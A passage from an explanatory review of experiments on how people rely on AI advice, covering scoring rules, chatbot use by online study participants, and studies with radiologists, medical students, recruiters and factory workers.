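The person also needs to know roughly how signals relate to states, such as how common delays are and how often the AI is right when it predicts one. The best decision is then the action with the highest average score given the signal.

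In their example, the scoring rule is:

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | gain $0.50 | lose $1.00 |
| Do not book | lose $0.50 | gain $0.80 |

Suppose the AI predicts that a flight will be on time, and such predictions are right 60% of the time. Booking loses 10 cents on average (0.6 × 0.50 − 0.4 × 1.00). Not booking gains 2 cents (0.4 × 0.80 − 0.6 × 0.50). A participant who knows these payoffs should turn the flight down.

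Now suppose the researchers do not state the payoffs. One participant imagines being stranded at an airport, treats a delay as the worse mistake and does not book. Another assumes the aim is to be right as often as possible, and books because the flight will probably be on time. Both choices make sense, and the participants disagree about the goal, not about the AI. But if the researchers count only accuracy, they will record underreliance whenever the first participant turns down a flight that leaves on time.

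Stating the goal does not help if participants cannot tell which advice to doubt. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, an earlier version of the paper, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) point out that very different patterns of error can produce the same accuracy figure. For example, an AI might predict delays for 30 of 100 flights and be right about 80 of the 100. If all 20 mistakes are false alarms, only 10 of the 30 predicted delays will happen, so participants who want to be right should ignore those predictions. If all 20 mistakes are missed delays, every predicted delay will happen, so participants should always believe them. Participants who are told only "80% accurate" cannot know which pattern applies. They could work it out if they also knew how common delays are, since 10 flights are late in the first pattern and 50 in the second.

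### How many studies passed

Hullman and colleagues applied this standard to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published from 2018 to 2021 and taken from the survey by Lai and colleagues. Seven studies asked only for opinions or reactions, such as whether a system seemed fair. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

| Did participants have enough information to identify the best decision? | Studies out of 39 |
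|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Yes, in some conditions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| The paper does not give enough detail to tell | 4 |

In 25 of the 39 studies, the researchers judged answers by a different rule from the one they used for payment. This always happens with flat pay, which at least 14 studies used. The fraud analysts did not know the exact dollar-regret formula that the researchers later used to judge them.

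Hullman and colleagues found that researchers often told participants how accurate the AI had been on one set of cases, then showed them cases on which it did better or worse. Yin and colleagues did this deliberately in their speed-dating study. In Haduong and Smith's later experiment, participants did not know that the AI was right on only half of the hotel reviews, so those who accepted much of its advice were not necessarily reasoning poorly.

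A study that does not tell participants what good reasoning requires can still provide useful evidence. If researchers assign people at random and those with explanations get more answers right, the explanations probably helped. But the researchers cannot conclude that the people without explanations reasoned badly, because those people did not know the standard.

When participants have the full problem, researchers can look for the step where a decision went wrong. A person may start with a mistaken idea of how common delays are, misread the display, give the new information too much or too little weight, or choose an action that does not fit their own beliefs. An explanation might help someone read the display or weigh the information, but it would do little for someone who misunderstood the payoffs.

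The two reviews do not independently confirm each other, because both drew on Lai and colleagues' list. They also do not cover anything published after November 2023, so practice may have improved since.

### Paying people to report what they believe

A yes-or-no answer reveals little about what a person thinks. Under the flight payoffs, people should book whether they think the chance of delay is 5% or 35%. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend also asking for a probability. But people who are paid for the probability they report may earn more by exaggerating it.

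A proper scoring rule is one under which people can never expect to earn more by reporting something other than their true belief. The quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule, is a common example:

score = 1 − (outcome − reported probability)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a person believes that a flight has a 0.7 chance of being late. Reporting 0.7 scores 0.91 if the flight is late and 0.51 if it is not, which averages 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Reporting 1 scores 1 if the flight is late and 0 if it is not, which averages 0.70, so the person can expect a higher score from reporting what they believe.

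Leaving out the square seems like a harmless simplification, but it changes the best answer. The table gives the average score that this person can expect from each report:

| Reported probability | Quadratic rule | Same rule without the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the simplified rule, participants earn the most by claiming certainty. A researcher who took their stated confidence at face value would conclude that they were overconfident, when they were only trying to maximize their pay.

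Honest probabilities also let researchers work out which action each person should have taken under any set of payoffs. However, the quadratic rule penalizes small errors very lightly. If a perfect score earns $1, a person who believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.5 to save effort loses only 4 cents on average. Participants may also find the rule hard to understand.

### Objections to stating the goal

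Some researchers doubt that any of this is necessary. Jessica Hullman's blog post *In the real world people have goals and beliefs* responds to several reasons she has heard for leaving the goal unstated.

One objection to incentives is that they barely change what people do, which Camerer and Hogarth's review partly supports. Hullman replies that it does not matter whether incentives change the answers. If researchers have stated the goal, they can treat an answer as an attempt to reach it instead of guessing what each participant was trying to do.

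The paper with Kale and Hartline adds that people have little reason to respond to money when using the information on the screen can hardly raise their earnings. Suppose a study pays 10 cents per right answer and the AI is right on 15 of 20 cases. A participant who always agrees with the AI earns $1.50. One who reads every explanation carefully and catches two of the AI's five mistakes earns only 20 cents more. If people ignore the explanations in such a study, the bonus may have been too small to make reading them worthwhile.

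Hullman argues that researchers should give participants a goal even when the real task has no single one and stating one might seem artificial. People look at election forecasts out of curiosity, worry or a sense of duty, for example, but Hullman argues that they leave those motives behind when they enter an experiment. If researchers do not supply a goal, participants will each invent their own, and there is no reason to expect the resulting mixture to resemble people's motives in real life.

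A researcher who commented on the post gave the example of ranking job applicants' CVs. The correct ranking is unknown, so a study cannot pay participants for accuracy, but their rankings might still reveal how people hire. Hullman replied that watching recruiters fill a real job would be informative, but that asking people to rank CVs in a laboratory removes the goal that gives the ranking its meaning.

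The commenter had a better example, a study in which people estimated the chances that Britain would leave the European Union, that Greece would, that both would and that at least one would. Whatever the person's goal, the first two estimates should add up to the same total as the last two, and they reliably did. Researchers can check this consistency without a scoring rule, but the check does not help much in studies of AI advice, where the question is usually whether people are right.

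Critics also object that real people do not calculate like the ideal decision-maker in the definition. Hullman and colleagues agree, but they use the ideal as a benchmark for measuring how far people fall short, not to predict what people will do.

One of their own examples shows a more serious limit. In an imagined study of election forecasts, participants earn 25 cents whenever their candidate wins a simulated election, and their own votes have no effect on the result. Suppose the researchers charge 25 cents for voting and explain all the rules. A sensible participant will then never vote, so any votes will reflect confusion about the instructions. The decision problem is fully specified, but it no longer has much to do with why people vote. Hullman and colleagues concede that moving from the experiment to the real world will "always be a leap of faith".

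Performance pay can also be unfair to workers. It gives some people less money for the same time, often because they found the task harder. Kaur and colleagues note that equal pay avoids this but may weaken the incentive to try. They recommend setting a fair base pay before considering a bonus, and they discourage harsh penalties and very large bonuses, which can pressure people. Hullman and colleagues raise another fairness problem, which is that crowd workers can often interpret a task in several reasonable ways, but the people who set it pay for only one. Telling workers how the researchers will judge their answers removes that risk, even when the pay is flat.

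### When participants ask a chatbot

All of these schemes assume that participants do their own thinking, but participants can now ask a chatbot. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes uses ranging from translating instructions to having an AI agent complete the whole study.

Chatbot use is a particular problem for studies of AI advice, because the chatbot is another adviser that the researchers cannot see. Suppose ordinary participants accept half of the wrong advice, while those who check it with a good chatbot accept only 5%. Measured overreliance is 49.6% if 1% of participants check this way, and 45.5% if 10% do. A bonus that raised the share from 1% to 10% would therefore seem to reduce overreliance by about four points, even if nobody thought any harder.

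The most direct evidence of how often participants use AI to complete online studies comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and matched the conversations to the times of the studies those workers had completed. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026.

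Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, they had used it on only 1% of submissions, and that share did not rise over the period. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Just over half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, the formats that studies of AI advice typically use. Prolific's optional detector screens only open-ended questions.

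The true figure could be higher, because Sehgal and colleagues did not see conversations with other chatbots, which about three-quarters of the workers also used more than once a month. It could also be lower, because they studied only regular ChatGPT users, who probably ask for help more often than other workers. An average across all kinds of studies also hides large differences between tasks. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use* found that chatbot use remained common when Prolific workers summarised scientific abstracts, even after the researchers asked them not to use chatbots or made it harder to use them.

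Participants' apparent use of AI varies greatly by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They found that 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk either copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere or admitted using AI. Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure could easily be anywhere from 2% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance.

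After blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an opinion. When they simply asked Prolific workers not to use AI, they detected no AI use.

The food-plate and speed-dating experiments recruited participants on Mechanical Turk before ChatGPT existed, so this problem doesn't affect them. It may affect the first experiments by Haduong and Smith, which appeared in 2024.

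Programs that complete studies with no human involved are a separate threat. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, which outside researchers cannot examine. Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* reports that CloudResearch, another recruitment company, has since detected AI agents attempting surveys on its platforms.

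### Whether bonuses encourage chatbot use

Larger bonuses for right answers probably make participants more likely to consult an outside chatbot. Suppose the study's AI is right 75% of the time, the chatbot is right 95% of the time, and consulting it feels like 1 cent's worth of effort. Switching from the study's advice to the chatbot's raises the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points, so it is worth the effort only if a right answer earns more than 5 cents. A participant who wouldn't bother for 1 cent would have a clear reason to do so for 50 cents.

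The risk of losing the payment does little to offset this motive. Prolific and Mechanical Turk both prohibit participants from using AI, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. Yet researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, about the same share as for other submissions. They approved all 60 of the AI-assisted submissions to studies that Sehgal and colleagues could confirm had banned AI.

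There is little evidence on the effect of pay itself. Sehgal and colleagues found more chatbot use in studies with higher rewards, even after accounting for study length. But better-paid studies may also be harder, and they did not examine performance bonuses separately. A bonus is not necessary for chatbot use, since the participants Xu and Malkin flagged all received flat pay.

*ChatBench* (2025) includes a small comparison of two pilot studies, one with no bonus and one that paid $0.10 for each correct answer, up to $1.30. Participants answered questions both alone and with an AI chatbot that the researchers supplied. Average accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons. In 66 cases a person changed a wrong answer to a right one after using the supplied chatbot, and in 63 of them the new answer matched the chatbot's. The researchers take this as evidence that people did not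 use outside tools, but it is only partial evidence because another good chatbot would often give the same right answer.

In an ongoing randomised test, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) plan to recruit about 3,000 people on Prolific and vary the base pay and the bonus (none, low or high) independently. Some participants will also face technical barriers to AI use, or an appeal to their honesty and a fine. The researchers will look for signs of AI use in typing, mouse movements, switching between windows and the text of the answers. Their registration, last updated in May 2026, contains no results. The tasks it lists include probability problems, summaries and data labelling, but not decisions with AI advice.

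## From crowd workers to professionals who answer for their decisions

Bonuses, penalties and stories about deadly diseases are meant to make crowd workers care about their answers. Doctors, recruiters and factory inspectors already have reasons to care, and they know their subject, so explanations may affect them differently. Several experiments have tested professionals or trainees on tasks from their own work. The cases were old or made up for the study, so no answer changed a patient's treatment or an applicant's chance of a job, but the participants were the kind of people who oversee AI in practice.

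### Reasons that make wrong advice more convincing

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested 257 fourth- to sixth-year students at a Chinese medical school. Each student read 15 cases from a medical teaching question bank and, for each case, divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. The student then saw advice from GPT-4o, a large language model that was right about 73% of the time, and could divide the points again. Some students saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the reasons for it, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white blood cell count.

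Students earned 108 yuan on average under a quadratic rule, which rewards reporting honest probabilities. The researchers also donated up to 10 yuan per question to patients, giving more when the student's diagnosis was more accurate. All the students had the same incentives, so the experiment cannot show whether the payments or the donations changed anything.

The table gives the average probability that students assigned to the correct diagnosis:

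| First answer | AI advice | Before the advice | After the advice alone | After the advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| right | wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| wrong | right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| wrong | wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The reasons helped students who started with the wrong diagnosis and received good advice, but hurt those who started with the right diagnosis and received bad advice, although most of that harm came from the advice itself. The paper's introduction attributes this 14-point loss to students who were unsure at first, but in the detailed results it occurs among students whose first answer was right.

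Across all cases, explanations raised the probability of a correct diagnosis by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. Because the advice was usually right, the net gain was about 3.3 points. The abstract gives smaller effects of 4.3 and 4.6 points, but those would produce a net gain of only 1.9 points, so the larger figures are probably correct. If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise average accuracy with any AI that is right more than 44% of the time.

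Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was. Suppose a student gives a diagnosis a 40% chance, and an AI that is right 73% of the time then recommends it. If the AI's errors are spread evenly over the other four diagnoses, the student should raise the figure to

0.40 × 0.73 ÷ (0.40 × 0.73 + 0.60 × 0.27 ÷ 4) = 88%

A student who raises it to 95% is treating the AI as if it were right about 88% of the time, which was the average implied accuracy among students who saw reasons for correct advice. For wrong advice with reasons, the average was 79%, still above the AI's true accuracy of 73%. Students who saw no reasons also overrated the AI, but by less.

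This benchmark accounts only for how often the AI is right. A good reason can also alert a student to a symptom they had overlooked, and then a larger change of mind is sensible. The harm from reasons given in support of wrong advice does not depend on the benchmark.

### Professionals who make too little of good advice

Medical students may trust advice too much because they are still learning, but practising radiologists trusted it too little in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. They saw only the X-ray for some readings, and for others they also saw the patient's history, an AI's probability for each condition, or both. The AI gave no explanations. The radiologists reported their own probability for each condition, and the researchers compared it with the joint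 judgment of five chest specialists. A radiologist who reported 70% for a condition that the specialists judged to be present was off by 30 points.

On average, the radiologists were off by about 22 points. Seeing the patient's history reduced this by about 1 point. Seeing the AI's predictions made no measurable difference, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did move their answers towards the AI's, but this helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out.

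Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI's prediction, taken alone, would multiply the odds by 4. If the prediction is based on separate evidence, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. But if it is based only on the same shadow, they should stay at 4 to 1. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight and treats its evidence as separate ends up at 8 to 1, or 89%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second. An explanation that showed which parts of the image the prediction was based on might help radiologists tell these cases apart, but the experiment did not test one.

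The study did test the effect of pay. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that paid a fixed amount per piece of work, which rewards speed. The researchers randomly chose some of them to be eligible for a $120 bonus for accuracy. The bonus had no significant effect on accuracy. Without the AI or the patient's history, it changed the average error by 0.0 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 points either way. It also did not measurably change the effect of the AI.

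Radiologists eligible for the bonus seemed to follow the AI more closely. Without patient history, seeing the AI's prediction brought their answers 5.4 points closer to it, compared with 3.3 points for the others. Performance pay also increased reliance on the AI in the apartment-pricing study. But for the radiologists, a joint test of all the bonus's effects on this measure was not significant (p = 0.17), so the difference may be due to chance.

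The $120 bonus was also a weaker incentive than it seems. The researchers set the rule so that about 30% of participants in a pilot study would win, and a radiologist's chance of winning rose as their squared error fell. If this relationship were linear, a radiologist with a 30% chance who cut their squared error by a tenth would raise that chance to 37%. The improvement would be worth $8.40 on average, for a session that covered dozens of patients.

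Taking part in a study does not seem to have made the radiologists careless. Those who had the patient's history but no AI disagreed with the specialists on the two main conditions about 19% of the time, as did the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays, when real patients depended on the result. The difference was 0.0 percentage points, give or take 3. But the two groups were different people, and software had to turn the hospital's written reports into yes-or-no answers, so the comparison could have missed a small effect of real stakes. In the older mammography study, the same radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory.

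Recruiters also overruled good advice. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online platform to screen 44 job applications each. The advertisement described the work as screening for a large organisation, so the recruiters had reason to believe that their choices mattered. The applications actually came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics. The recruiters had to judge applicants on mathematical ability alone, so each decision had a known right answer. They earned their usual hourly rate, $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy, with the same bonus rule for everyone.

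Some recruiters worked alone, and the others received recommendations without explanations. They knew roughly how often their AI was right. The figures below cover the last 32 applications, and combine the average for recruiters without an AI with the estimated effect of each AI:

| AI | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 s |
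| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 s |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 s |
| Always right | 85% | 85% | 19 s |

Dell'Acqua concludes that a good AI can make people stop paying attention, so a worse one may be the better partner. The time recruiters spent on each application supports the first claim. The evidence for the second is thin, because recruiters with the 75% AI and the 85% AI made almost the same number of right decisions (p = 0.52). Those with the worse AI did better only on a ten-point score that also included their confidence (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with additional controls).

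Inattention also doesn't explain the accuracy of the group with the 85% AI. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation without looking would have been right about 85% of the time, but the group was right only 74% of the time. They lost accuracy by overruling the AI when it was right. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong overruled it on 15% of applications.

*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* that overstates this result. Mollick writes that recruiters with the good AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's results, those with the good AI did about two points better, a difference that could be due to chance.

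### The same circuit boards for factory workers and crowd workers

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with factory workers and radiologists. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers approved or rejected 200 circuit boards by comparing photographs of them with a picture of a faultless board. All the workers saw an AI's quality score for each board, from 0 to 100, and some also saw a heatmap marking where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with a score and, for some, a heatmap. The factory workers received only their normal salary, and the radiologists' fee did not depend on performance.

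Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of two shares, the share of faulty items that people caught and the share of sound items that they passed:

| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
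| Right advice rejected | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy significantly in both groups, mainly because people rejected correct advice less often. The AI's published accuracy implies it was wrong on five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. Factory workers who saw only the score overruled about 13 of the 195 right answers, while those with heatmaps overruled about 3. The figures for wrong advice rest on five images per person. The rise in overreliance among the radiologists amounts to about a third of an X-ray per radiologist, and the paper reports no significance test for it.

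The radiologists' whole gain with the heatmaps came from raising fewer false alarms, which by calculation fell from about 32% of the clean X-rays to 23%. They did not find more lesions.

Senoner and colleagues then gave the circuit boards to crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points for the crowd workers and 7.7 points for the factory workers. They raised the share of defects found by 11.3 points for the crowd workers and 11.0 points for the factory workers. By a rough calculation, the 1.4-point gap in balanced accuracy is only half its standard error, so the data are compatible with anything from crowd workers gaining 4 points more to factory workers gaining 7 points more.

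This comparison is more informative than comparing a crowd study from one paper with a clinical study from another, because the images, the AI and the explanation were the same. But experience may matter little for inspecting circuit boards. The heatmap marks a spot, and anyone can compare that spot with the picture of a faultless board and see that a part is missing. This makes checking almost effortless, as a highlighted path does in a maze. Interpreting a marked spot on a chest X-ray still takes training, and the comparison with crowd workers did not cover the X-rays.

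### Having to answer for a decision

None of these experiments varied whether participants had to justify their answers to anyone. Aviation researchers did in the 1990s, because they worried that cockpit automation was creating new kinds of mistakes. Skitka, in *Automation*, distinguishes two kinds. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid doesn't report it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it.

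In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students taking part for course credit flew simulated flights while watching a set of gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed 3.9 of these on average. Students with the aid still got more events right overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it.

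Commission errors are close to what studies of AI advice call overreliance. Omission errors are harder to find in those studies because the AI usually offers an answer on every case. An inspector who looks closely only at the items an AI has flagged could make many omission errors, and an explanation can't help with a problem the AI didn't flag.

Two studies tried accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's performance to someone else, as a remedy. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested it on two groups of participants and, as the title indicates, reported a benefit. Their results depended on whether participants felt accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability did not significantly change performance. They considered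 separately how accountable the pilots reported feeling. Pilots may already feel responsible for a flight, even a simulated one, so an experimenter's demand that they justify their performance may add little.

People who are held accountable can be judged on how they reached a decision, whereas a bonus depends only on the result. If two radiologists miss the same tumour after the AI has called the scan clear, both lose the same bonus. If they have to answer for the miss, the one who examined the scan and misjudged a faint shadow has a better defence than the one who signed the report without looking. Accountability can therefore give people a reason to check even when they expect the AI to be right.

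It can also push people towards the AI's answer, as in the earlier example where only mistakes that people made alone cost them money. An explanation gives the doctor reasons to repeat later, a benefit that no bonus measures. This could make explanations more valuable to professionals, or make professionals more likely to accept a wrong answer that comes with good-sounding reasons. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

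A crowd worker's bonus has a known size and ends with the session, but a professional may face a complaint or lawsuit years after a decision and lose their career over it.

The recruiters probably came closest to being accountable. They thought they were working for a client, and the platform recorded clients' feedback on them. Many said their main aim was to satisfy the client.

### How working conditions change the value of an explanation

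Professionals can check explanations that lay people cannot, so studies with crowd workers probably understate the value of explanations that take knowledge to use. The evidence for this is weak. In the circuit-board study, the two groups showed no clear difference, but the task required little knowledge. The biography study by Zhang and colleagues offers indirect support, because highlighted words helped only on the easier cases.

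Explanations can also add less for people with more expertise. Medical students whose first diagnosis was correct gained only 0.6 points from explanations of correct advice. Dell'Acqua reports that the benefit of the 75% AI came from the more experienced recruiters, who gained 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the less experienced. That difference is smaller than its standard error, so it is weak evidence that experience mattered.

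The time pressure of a caseload has a clearer effect. Online participants can usually take their time, but inspectors have a queue of cases to get through. In Haduong and Smith's later experiment, written explanations no longer helped when people had 30 seconds per review. Studies without time pressure therefore probably overstate the value of explanations that people have to read. Explanations that people can take in at a glance seem to avoid this problem. The factory workers had 35 minutes for 200 boards, and they spent about five seconds on each with or without the heatmap.

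In the mazes, participants got feedback during practice on whether they had been right, which may have taught them when to doubt the AI. Radiologists often get no such feedback. Agarwal and colleagues point out that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that further tests depend on what the radiologist recommends, so a missed finding may never come to light. Studies that give feedback therefore probably overstate how well radiologists would learn to use an explanation, though studies without it may understate an explanation's value in jobs such as fraud review, where analysts find out about some of their mistakes.

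There is little evidence about learning. According to the abstract of the recruitment study, recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it better. They had feedback on only the first 12 applications, and their advantage over recruiters without an AI was about the same in both halves of the remaining 32 (3.3 and 3.1 points).

The AI's error rate matters more. Researchers often choose cases so that the AI errs on 20% to 50% of them, which gives participants good reason to look for mistakes. An AI used at work may err far less often. Skitka's students missed about 40% of the events that their mostly reliable aid failed to announce. The recruiters spent 19 seconds on an application with the 85% accurate AI and 30 seconds with the 75% accurate one. Studies in which the AI errs often therefore probably overstate how much people will use explanations to catch its mistakes.

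The same studies may understate the overall gain in accuracy. When an AI is usually right, an explanation helps mainly by persuading people to accept good advice. If the effects on the medical students stayed the same size, explanations would add only 0.7 points to average accuracy with an AI that is right half of the time, as in Haduong and Smith's hotel reviews, but 5.7 points with an AI that is right 95% of the time. However, they would also persuade people to accept the AI's rare errors, and in medicine one serious error could outweigh many small gains.

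Liability affects which mistakes people try to avoid. The radiologists in the heatmap experiment found 90% of the lesions, while the AI alone found 71%, but they also raised many false alarms. Senoner and colleagues attribute this to a missed lesion having worse consequences than a false alarm. Neither mistake had consequences in the experiment, so the radiologists seem to have brought their caution from clinical practice.

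Agarwal and colleagues estimated this weighting from the radiologists' decisions about follow-up. For the two main conditions, the typical radiologist treated a missed case as about twice as bad as a false alarm, though more than a quarter of the estimates showed false alarms as worse. Across all the conditions in the study, the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as about 1.5 times as bad as a miss. Most crowd studies count every mistake equally, so for work in which a miss is worse, they probably overstate the value of explanations that, like the X-ray heatmaps, help by reducing false alarms.

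Habit is the hardest condition to reproduce in a study that lasts an hour. Users pay attention to a new explanation but may ignore one that has appeared on every case for a year. One of the fraud analysts said in an interview that, even during a single experiment, they stopped using the explanations when they did not make sense. Short studies therefore probably overstate the lasting value of explanations, but one interview remark is weak evidence for this.

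The longest of the radiology experiments offers a partial test, because its AI predictions came without explanations. In it, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients' X-rays in four sessions, each at least two weeks after the one before. The time per patient fell by about 80 seconds between the first session and the last, but the effect of the AI's predictions on accuracy did not change measurably, so practice had not made the radiologists better at combining the AI's judgment with their own.

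### Whether crowd workers can stand in for professionals

Some researchers think that studies with crowd workers mislead people about human oversight. Senoner and colleagues argue that a realistic estimate of the effect of explanations requires testing them on a real task with the experts who perform it. The experiments with professionals give this view some support. Much of the research with crowd workers asks how to stop people from accepting wrong answers, but professionals often had a different problem. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and recruiters and factory workers overruled it when it was right. A hospital that chose an explanation because it made crowd workers more sceptical could make its radiologists' mistakes worse.

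The other view is that simple studies isolate mechanisms that professionals share. Written reasons made medical students more likely to follow both right and wrong advice, as explanations had for participants without medical training in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Explanations that make an answer easy to check helped both crowd workers on maze tasks and factory workers at Siemens. A bonus for accuracy did not significantly change how accurately radiologists read X-rays, much as a smaller bonus had not changed how closely people followed a model's predictions about speed dates. A crowd study can test such a mechanism on hundreds of people, with errors planted where the researchers want them, while the retailer in the fraud experiments could provide only three analysts.

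The factory experiment does not fit the first view well. Senoner and colleagues found large benefits with experts, where many crowd studies had found none, but then found nearly the same benefit with crowd workers. For circuit boards, at least, the kind of task and explanation seems to have mattered more than who took part. It is therefore risky to dismiss a result only because the participants were crowd workers, or to trust one only because they were professionals if the task was unlike their work.

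Crowd studies are more reliable for testing whether an explanation helps people see that an answer is wrong than for estimating how much it would improve a hospital's decisions. That improvement depends on how often the hospital's AI errs, which mistakes its doctors fear and how much time they have. The X-ray heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by almost five points, but the radiologists found 90.4% of the lung lesions both with and without them. Crowd workers without the radiologists' training and fear of missing something would probably have produced different results.
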